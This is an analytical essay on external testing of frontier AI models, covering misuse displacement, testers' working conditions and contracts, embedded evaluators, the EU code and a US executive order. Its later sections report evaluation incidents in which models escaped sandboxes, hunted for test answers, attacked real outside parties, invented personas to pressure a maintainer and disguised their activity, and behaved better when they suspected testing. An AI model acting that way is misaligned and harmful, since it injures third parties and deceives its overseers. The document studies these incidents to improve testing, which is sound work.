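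These cases do not establish a failure rate. Security firms publicise their most alarming discoveries, partly because they sell protection against them, and they don't publicise products in which they found nothing. ChatGPT Agent, in which CAISI found two flaws after launch, could also have been included as a fourth case. A fair estimate would need a list of all comparable launches, including those with no reported flaws or misuse.

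### Misuse, and where it moves

Much of the public evidence of misuse comes from developers' reports, because developers can see activity on their users' accounts. The victim of a phishing campaign usually cannot tell whether a criminal wrote the message with an AI model, let alone which one.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the best-known example. Anthropic revealed in November 2025 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations, including government agencies and financial institutions. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Serious misuse therefore got past the safeguards of a company that works closely with outside testers, but this case doesn't show how many other groups tried and gave up.

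Such reports also depend on how hard a developer looks and how much it is willing to publish. A developer that improves its monitoring will probably find more misuse, and may look worse than a rival that never checks. No developer can report what people do with a model after downloading it and running it on their own computers.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre can see more of the targets. In November 2026, it warned that attacks had risen markedly since September, CyberScoop reported. It said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. It considered the methods faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new.

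Impressions formed from the news are much less reliable. Oathout and colleagues describe five days that month when Microsoft's e-mail went down, American flights stopped for four hours, and customers of three large banks could not reach their accounts. Many people suspected an AI-assisted attack. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade, the aviation regulator blamed old equipment, and Chase, one of the banks, found a software bug.

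The agency's warning points to a limit on what testing any one product can achieve. If a criminal who meets a refusal from one model simply moves to another, the safeguard has displaced the misuse without preventing it. The effect is easy to express. Suppose that safeguards stop a share b of misuse on a product, that a share s of the people they stop turn to a substitute, and that the substitute is u times as useful to them. The total harm then falls by

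b × (1 − s × u)

In an invented example, fixes block 90 per cent of a product's misuse, 80 per cent of the blocked misuse moves to a substitute, and the substitute is 70 per cent as useful for causing harm. Total harm then falls by about 40 per cent, though the developer's own records would show a fall of 90 per cent. If the substitute were just as useful as the original, harm would fall by only 18 per cent.

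The best evidence that substitutes are easy to find comes from Scale AI, where Oathout and colleagues work. In September 2026 it sent six models 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. The requests, written by people, covered eight kinds of attack and 20 ways of persuading a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted a reply as a violation if it served an attack and was specific enough to act on. The most compliant model, which anyone can download, produced violations on 44 per cent of the requests. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two were under 1 per cent.

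Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, so it benefits from the impression that models differ greatly and that someone needs to measure the differences. The comparison also used only single-message requests, whereas real attackers hold long conversations or let an agent write and run code. The judge may have made mistakes, and a violation rate doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain, since a weak model may readily give advice that does not work. Still, a gap between 44 per cent and less than 1 per cent is too large to come from the scoring alone.

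Misuse could also move between closed models, because one that fails on 15 per cent of requests is a much easier target than one that fails on fewer than 1 per cent. The figures do not show that outside testing caused this difference, since some developers may have spent more on their safeguards.

Oathout and colleagues argue against refusing too much because refusals can displace attackers to other models. For example, if a model will not explain how to scan a network for open connections, an honest developer loses help while an attacker switches to a more permissive model. This argument is persuasive for common knowledge but less so for work that only the strongest models can do, because an attacker who has to switch loses capability. That loss may already be small for some attacks, judging by the attack scores of GLM-5.3, a downloadable model.

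A criminal who buys access to someone else's account is still using the same model, so he still faces its refusals and classifiers. But he can get around a ban by buying another account when the first one closes. Testers measuring how well a product resists misuse should therefore not assume that losing an account ends an attack.

### What a new flaw or a quiet period can show

Testers can remove half of a product's flaws and still leave many for others to find, as in the earlier example of a product with 20 flaws. The discovery of ZombieAgent therefore doesn't show that the testing of ChatGPT's connectors failed. Judging that testing would require knowing how many additional serious flaws would have surfaced without it, which can't be determined from a single discovery.

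A rise in attacks does not reliably show that testing has failed either, because models are becoming more capable and more people have access to them. The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed 9 per cent of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50 per cent two years later. If attackers make three times as many attempts while better safeguards halve the share that succeed, successful attacks still rise by 50 per cent.

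A period without reported flaws is just as hard to interpret. New software may have one because nobody knows it well yet, which *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) calls the honeymoon effect. OpenBSD's record suggests that a short period without reports proves little. Ozment and Schechter estimate that its old flaws were reported about once every 20 days at the start of their study and once every 42 days at the end. It took 43 days for someone to report AgentForger. If reports arrive at random, the chance of going that long without one is 11 per cent at OpenBSD's earlier rate and 36 per cent at its later one. Such a gap is therefore about three times as likely with the later, cleaner version of OpenBSD, but the same model implies that even this version still contained about 40 of the old flaws.

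People may also find flaws in AI products and never report them properly. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the systems accept different kinds of problems, collect different information and often do not share what they receive. Only three let people report anonymously. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues built a common form that can send one report to several developers and databases. If many people use the form, the number of recorded flaws will probably rise at first, even if products are no less safe.

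Developers could make the record more useful without waiting for a common system. For every serious flaw found after launch, they could publish whether anyone had tested that part of the product beforehand, with what access and for how long. Over enough launches, this would show whether flaws mostly come from parts that nobody examined or from parts that testers examined and thought safe. Wider testing would address the first problem, and better testers or more time would address the second. OpenAI could start with ZombieAgent by publishing what the two outside groups tried against the connectors.

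## Interviews, contracts and rules: the conditions under which testers work

Before a company can publish what its testers tried, it has to give them a fair chance to find flaws. That depends on when it brings them in, how long they have, who pays them and who decides what they may publish. Interviews, contracts and official rules provide evidence about these conditions. This evidence helps to show which steps between finding a flaw and preventing harm are likely to fail, though it does not measure harm.

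### When testing comes late

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems, study how to do so or manage the risks. Eleven said that testing began after engineers had built the software, and four described testing just before the public release. At that stage a serious finding can mean redesigning a product that the company has already paid for. Ren and colleagues found that managers and clients often resisted such findings.

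One tester worked for a firm that clients hire to attack their products. While testing weather-prediction software, his team got into the back-end systems, paused the sensors linked to the AI, and produced fake reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought they could use the reports on social media to attract customers. They ordered the team to stop once it had shown that the flaw was in the system's architecture and that the defenders could not fix it. Another contract tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

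The weather team found and reported the flaw, so the failure came at the repair stage. Such pressure can also weaken the search for flaws, because testers who have learned that clients dislike serious findings may look for smaller ones next time.

Testers often had little standing. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who worked with violent or pornographic material. One interviewee said managers had gradually moved the pornographic material to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. Inexperienced or exhausted testers will probably find fewer flaws, and junior testers may struggle to get senior engineers to fix the flaws they do find.

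The interviews also contain an argument for using outsiders. A university researcher said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to attack it where the developers expect and have already built defences. Another interviewee, an outside expert, recalled a manager who told testers to use their imagination and skip any strategy already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. If every tester follows that advice, nobody checks whether old fixes still work.

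It is hard to say how common these problems are. Ren and colleagues found interviewees through social networks and asked them to suggest others, so some may have had similar experiences. Most interviewees were in their twenties, and more than half had less than a year's experience of this work. Only two were contract testers and only one was an outside expert, while the rest were mainly company employees and university researchers. The products they described include a virtual try-on app and a therapy chatbot, which are very different from a leading developer's newest model.

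The study is therefore better evidence of how a finding can fail to produce a fix than of how often this happens. Something similar may have happened in the United States, where OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft against launching Bing Chat too early. Anthropic, by contrast, restructured a classifier after government testers broke it, which was presumably more work than blocking one jailbreak.

Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development and studying both vulnerable and malicious users. Fixing a flaw early takes less work because engineers have not yet built much on top of the faulty part. The finished product still needs testing, because some flaws arise only when engineers connect the parts.

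### "Security theater"

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues warned that red teaming can become "security theater", which reassures people without making them safer. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, Feffer's team recommends that organisations define the goals of an exercise, base it on realistic threats, and establish how they will report, disclose and fix what testers find.

Some of the Chinese interviews fit the warning well. The outside expert tested a government chatbot with a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, writing prompts to see whether the bot would repeat any of them. A bot could pass this test and still help a fraudster without using any of the listed terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety but would aim to be "the second least", which would be enough to avoid the regulators' attention.

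Other practitioners defended the work. One of Ren's interviewees called it very meaningful because he was testing how systems and people responded to attacks. The team behind the therapy chatbot contacted test users who showed signs of distress and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. These examples show that some testers take the work seriously, but they do not resolve the objection that employers may ignore the results.

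Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) offer a fuller reply in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work for testing organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They share the fear that outside review could become a "checkbox exercise", but propose to make it more rigorous by rating each audit on a four-level scale, according to how far the auditor has to rely on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the first level. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which nobody can yet do.

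The testing organisations would gain work if companies adopted this plan, but the rating is still a good idea because it would let a customer distinguish a week of questions through an ordinary interface from a review of the company's internal records. It would not show whether the company acted on the findings. The best evidence of that is a list of what the company changed, such as OpenAI's record of the gpt-oss reviewers' recommendations.

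### How much time testers get

Outside evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks, and companies often compress the work into days, according to Brundage and colleagues, who contrast this with the months that certification takes in aviation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The GPT-4 testers had months but spent only 10 to 40 hours each.

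Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, build software that helps the model show what it can do, or repeat tests that went wrong. Brundage and colleagues write that tests can go wrong because of software faults that appear only after hours of testing, strict limits on the number of requests, or developers replacing the model with a weaker version when their servers are busy. If the developer updates the model halfway through testing, the earlier results may no longer apply.

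Shortening the test window cuts the time for attacks by a larger proportion, because preparation takes up a bigger share of a short window. In an invented example, five testers each work eight hours a day and need three days to set up. A five-day window leaves them 80 hours for attacks. A 20-day window is four times as long but leaves 680 hours, more than eight times as many. If a flaw takes an average of 500 hours to find, and each hour offers the same chance of finding it, the testers have a 15 per cent chance of finding it in the short window and a 74 per cent chance in the long one.

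A short testing window limits some jobs less than others. UK AISI often needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. But testers who find a jailbreak on the fourth day of a five-day window will probably not see the fix or get to test whether it holds. Time also matters a great deal in capability evaluations, where a model may fail a task only because the evaluators had no time to give it suitable tools.

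The usual benchmark for evaluations is 20 business days, or four weeks. It comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out what developers that sign it should do about the most serious risks. Charnock and colleagues write in some places that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code, and in others that the Code requires this minimum. The difference matters to a company in a hurry, because the first wording leaves room for exceptions.

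In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading developer that had given outside evaluators more than this. At least one may have done so since. Private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 about five weeks before its launch, which would exceed the benchmark if they kept their access throughout. Such cases do not establish a norm. Brundage and colleagues also note that developers often change a product after release without letting outsiders test it again.

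If testers get more time, the developer needs staff to supervise them for longer, and it may have to delay the release or start testing with a version that later training makes obsolete. It could reduce the problem of obsolete versions by giving testers an early version for four weeks and the final one for several more days, so that they can retry their best attacks.

### What the contracts allow

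According to Brundage and colleagues, contracts between developers and testers are almost always confidential, and the two sides negotiate each one separately. Some developers do not name their testers. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessments without identifying who did them. OpenAI has been more open, publishing excerpts from its agreements in November 2025.

Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements in return for access to non-public information. They may use their results for non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so the assessors could not have published these excerpts from it themselves without permission.

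One definition of confidential information in the excerpts covers whatever an assessor produces with a model, or a version of it, that is still not public on the proposed date of publication. A jailbreak that a tester finds in an early version may therefore remain confidential even after OpenAI puts a later version on sale. Results from a helpful-only model could remain confidential indefinitely. Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, exempts research based on the public version and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets.

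Testers bound by confidentiality can still tell OpenAI about a flaw. Confidentiality probably makes reporting easier, since the two sides can discuss unreleased models and share working attacks without helping criminals. But if OpenAI decides not to fix a flaw, the tester may be unable to warn anybody else, so the company is under less pressure to act.

Control over publication can also distort what the public learns. Suppose that four out of ten assessments are unfavourable. If a company approves all the favourable reports but only half the unfavourable ones, readers will see eight reports, two of them unfavourable, and will think that a quarter of the assessments went badly when the true share was 40 per cent. OpenAI has published some unfavourable results, including UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and the excerpts do not show that it suppresses others. But outsiders cannot check this,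 because they do not know how many reports the company has declined to approve.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, either in money or by covering their use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but assessors may still hope for another contract. Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill for access, which can matter more to a research group than the fee. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. They recommend disclosing auditors' financial ties, having people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, and finding ways to pay auditors that do not depend on the company under review.

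Contracts matter differently when testers examine account bans and monitoring. A tester whose account the developer never bans cannot find out how the product treats an ordinary attacker. Someone who tests this without permission breaks the terms of use and may lose the account or face legal action. Brundage and colleagues therefore want "safe harbors", promises or laws that protect people who test in good faith and follow accepted practices. These would help testers find weaknesses in the monitoring and report them without fear.

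### Assessors inside the company

In autumn 2026 two developers began letting outside assessors work inside their companies for longer periods. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who oversee them, had just argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Like METR after its GPT-5 evaluation, Apollo argued that testing just before release can come too late, because a dangerous model may already have caused trouble inside the company. Outsiders who see only the model also learn little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use.

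Anthropic acted first, and in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) it compared the new assessors to the examiners who work inside banks. Six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

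OpenAI announced its version a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The two arrangements differ most in their scope:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Assessors | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
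| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

A company's power to redact can matter more than its lack of a veto. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because this information could help other AI developers.

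METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they would not if the contract had also kept the redactions secret. They still cannot check the reasoning, which is a serious limitation because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have chosen a different one.

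*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered "No" in September, after Anthropic had promised the arrangement but before it began. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, that it is not independent enough, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees have desks. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

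The point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank cannot remove an examiner, whose powers come from the law, whereas Anthropic can end its arrangement, though doing so soon after an unfavourable report would look bad. The complaint about social ties is a weaker reason to reject the arrangement, since few people have the necessary skills and many of them know one another, but it is a good reason to have several organisations look at the same evidence. Access is also not enough. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests.

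OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the company's pilot programme seemed much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but judged that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge of 12 September. The pilot may still satisfy a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

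Apollo Research and Transluce have both described the conditions of their work with OpenAI. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages a model to undermine its developers' control and whether this happens while staff use the model internally. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. The right to publish the scope of an assessment is valuable because an assessor who agrees to a narrow scope may do excellent work within it and still miss a danger elsewhere.

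It is reasonable for OpenAI to be able to request delays, because publishing a working attack before the flaw is fixed would help criminals. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company's seven principles for outside assessors included time to fix findings before publication. But without a firm limit on the delay, the company has less reason to fix flaws quickly. The software industry usually allows 90 days, which would have been enough even for the slow repair of ZombieAgent.

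Embedded assessors should make it easier to find flaws, because they can examine a model months before launch, when flaws are also easier to fix. So far, though, Apollo and Transluce are studying whether models deceive or resist their developers. This could reveal problems that no two-week test would find, but neither group is looking for flaws that would let a stranger read a user's mail. Companies will still need penetration testers to find those.

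### The European code

Besides its benchmark for time, the EU's Code sets out what developers that sign it should give outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues list appropriate access to the model, information about it and adequate resources. Evaluators are supposed to assess both what the model can do and whether its safeguards work under attack. Where relevant to the risk and the method, they should also receive material such as the developer's instructions to the model, information about its training data and earlier test results.

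The Code also helps evaluators tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. For monitoring after release, the Code asks developers to give outsiders access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators probably need the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are similar.

The main difficulty is interpreting the word "appropriate". The Code allows three standards: accepted best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues suggest what each would mean in practice. Under the first, evaluators could query several versions of a model, with and without its filters. Under the second, they could also retrain it on their own data. The third would let them examine its internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already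 provide the second level of access without much risk.

This is their interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. Any standard based on current practice is also partly circular. If most developers give evaluators little access, a company can argue that this is what the industry accepts. However, Charnock and colleagues note that following best practice is not always enough to comply.

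The Code mainly strengthens the first step of the chain, finding flaws. Its requirement to test safeguards under attack may also help show whether fixes hold, if developers invite evaluators back after a repair. How often developers must do so depends partly on what counts as a new model. Brundage and colleagues say the Code has criteria for when one model is "similarly safe" to another, and think someone will eventually need to write similar criteria for smaller changes to a product.

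### The American order

The United States has chosen a voluntary system centred on national security. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a framework that developers could choose to join.

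Under this framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these partners, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release.

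The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. They contain about 21 working days, close to the European benchmark. But the European figure is a minimum and the American one a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still comply with the order. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, reports that the White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness, and that the final version cut the review period to 30 days from the 90 in an earlier draft.

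The order could improve several steps. Government testers know how foreign intelligence services attack, which should help them find dangerous abilities that a company's staff would miss. Early access gives defenders a head start, as in Project Glasswing. The order also directed the Treasury and other agencies to set up a clearing house to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which patches are most urgent. If it works, the clearing house would help turn reports into patches, the step where Glasswing had the most trouble.

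The order does less to ensure that a developer fixes its own model. If the government found a serious weakness on the last day of its access, the order would not require the company to delay the release. But the government has other powers, and later in June its restrictions led Anthropic to suspend two models. A developer may therefore take even a voluntary request seriously. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, which helps to explain why the government wants fast releases as well as early warning.

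Secrecy makes the results hard for outsiders to judge. There are good reasons to classify the hacking tests, since a public test could teach attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. The order also provides for confidentiality and non-disclosure rules to protect what developers share. But customers and rival laboratories cannot learn from findings that stay inside the government, and nobody outside it can check whether the threshold is sensible.

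The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while federal agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who can work with classified material, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. They do depend on the government for it, and the proposal would add time and cost, but a second group of experts might well notice a badly chosen threshold.

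The Federation also criticises the lack of public criteria for trusted partners, a weakness similar to Glasswing's. It wants NIST, the standards agency, to publish criteria based on what each organisation does. This could give early access to the defenders who would use it best, though it would not reduce the number of flaws in any product.

CAISI, which some reports of late 2026 call CAISSI, has a less certain place in this system. The order does not name it, although its parent, the Commerce Department, takes part through NIST. Its independence is open to doubt because developers decide whether to give it access, and because it answers to an administration that says it will not "stifle this innovation" with burdensome rules. Government testers may worry about embarrassing a minister or slowing a national champion, much as private testers may worry about losing a client. These pressures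 affect the reporting of flaws more than the search for them, since staff can find a flaw and then struggle to get anyone to announce it.

CAISI and UK AISI have already tested some of the same models. If they tested the same version separately and each published a short verdict before seeing the other's, a large disagreement would at least alert outsiders to a mistake or to political pressure on one of them.

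## When the testing itself caused break-ins

Tests of a model's hacking ability can harm people outside the test. To find out what a skilled attacker could do with the model, testers turn off the classifiers that would normally block hacking requests, give the model a hard target and let it work alone for hours. Some also connect the model to the internet, as a real attacker would. If it then attacks the wrong computer, the disabled classifiers will not stop it.

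This happened in the summer of 2026 in tests involving UK AISI, the security firm Irregular and OpenAI itself:

| | UK AISI | Irregular | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake | Closed, but the models got out |
| Time of the break-ins or attempts | 25–28 July | Mostly May; earliest known case in January | July |
| First detection | Security alert on 28 July | Reviews of past tests in July | Hugging Face, the victim, by 16 July |
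| Known harm | None found | Break-ins at several organisations, with data taken and deleted | Break-in at Hugging Face, with some private data taken |

### UK AISI's open connection

On 25 July UK AISI began comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent must break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute counted 19 actions that went beyond the permitted scope, across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

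In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and made up several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly questioned the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

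On 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. It briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. However, the activity had begun up to three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the runs as they happened.

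UK AISI found no resulting harm. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

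The agents had internet access so that they could download tools. Their instructions listed the networks they were allowed to attack and some they were not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way.

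### Irregular's accidental one

Irregular tests new models for several leading developers, usually running thousands of simulations within two or three days. In one scenario, the model helped a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Staff had checked that the company's name was not in use, but Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that they missed an obscure real domain with the same name. The environment also had an open internet connection, although according to the instructions it had none. In a few runs, models attacked the real site, took credentials and reached a live database.

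Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations on 23 July, according to Forkast, and searched about 141,000 transcripts for problems. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in evaluations built by Irregular. In August it found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January. A later Anthropic assessment describes the damage. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. These tests therefore did more known harm than UK AISI's, even though UK AISI had deliberately left the connection open.

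Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July, and OpenAI disclosed it on 4 August. By August Meta's models were also known to be involved. Google was last, confirming in September that Gemini had broken into three company systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Irregular, all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue.

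Irregular says that issue came from a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which only the Opus 4.7 incident involved a company with a similar name. The other incidents may have shared only the open connection with that one.

Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts it searched. Trial runs beforehand would probably have missed a problem this rare. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of 1,000 trial runs will.

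### Hugging Face and OpenAI's own test

Tests run inside the company can also cause break-ins. In July, models in OpenAI's own evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, to look for the answers to their test. The models had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal server. OpenAI (2026) reported that they found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet.

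OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company missed early warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other on the server and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. They had the server rebuilt and restarted the evaluations, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI announced its part in it on 21 July.

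Difficult tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In Anthropic's January incident, the model similarly attacked outsiders after it had been unable to abort its task. Testers can reduce this risk with little effort by checking that each task has a permitted solution and giving the model a way to stop.

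### What the later reviews found

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. Constantin similarly called a single misconfigured environment a matter of supplier management. Anthropic has since changed its mind. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they were much more likely to identify the system as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

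The models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It made that assumption much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

UK AISI published its own analysis in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the summary Mythos 5 had written of its work just before it attacked the software project, edited it, and let the model continue from there with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually said that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still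 attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than facts about the victim. UK AISI's agents might have behaved better if their instructions had forbidden such attacks. But a failure rate of 12 per cent is much too high for a tester to rely on instructions alone.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would attack people outside the permitted scope:

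| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
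| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model might overcome the obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5. The newer Claude models' low rates are also uncertain evidence of better behaviour. These models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that their conduct was being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's rate, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack in a real setting, because it stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

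### Whether the knowledge was worth the harm

Anthropic acknowledges that the incidents revealed misbehaviour more severe than its pre-release checks had led it to expect. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's scope. A tendency to explain away evidence of harm could matter outside hacking tests, because developers increasingly let agents work for long periods without supervision. However, Anthropic thinks this tendency is unlikely to appear in ordinary use.

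A red team attacks with the owner's permission, but the software maintainer and the website owners, who bore the risk in these cases, had not given any. The Record reported that the incidents raised questions about liability, which are especially difficult when a vendor builds the environment, a developer supplies the model and a third party suffers the loss.

The later simulations also reproduced the behaviour without affecting anyone outside the test. Nobody had built those simulations before the incidents, however, and models that recognise a simulation may behave differently in it. Still, a well-isolated, monitored test would probably have revealed much of the same behaviour. The incidents are a strong reason to test capable agents, but they do little to justify doing so on an open network.

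The value of the tests also depended on somebody reading the results. Anthropic runs these evaluations before release, so it probably had the evidence about Mythos 5 before it gave the model to defenders in June, but nobody noticed it until July.

A serious accident can also reduce the amount of outside testing. UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations for about two months. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. Anthropic may have had reasons unrelated to the accident.

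### Running the tests more safely

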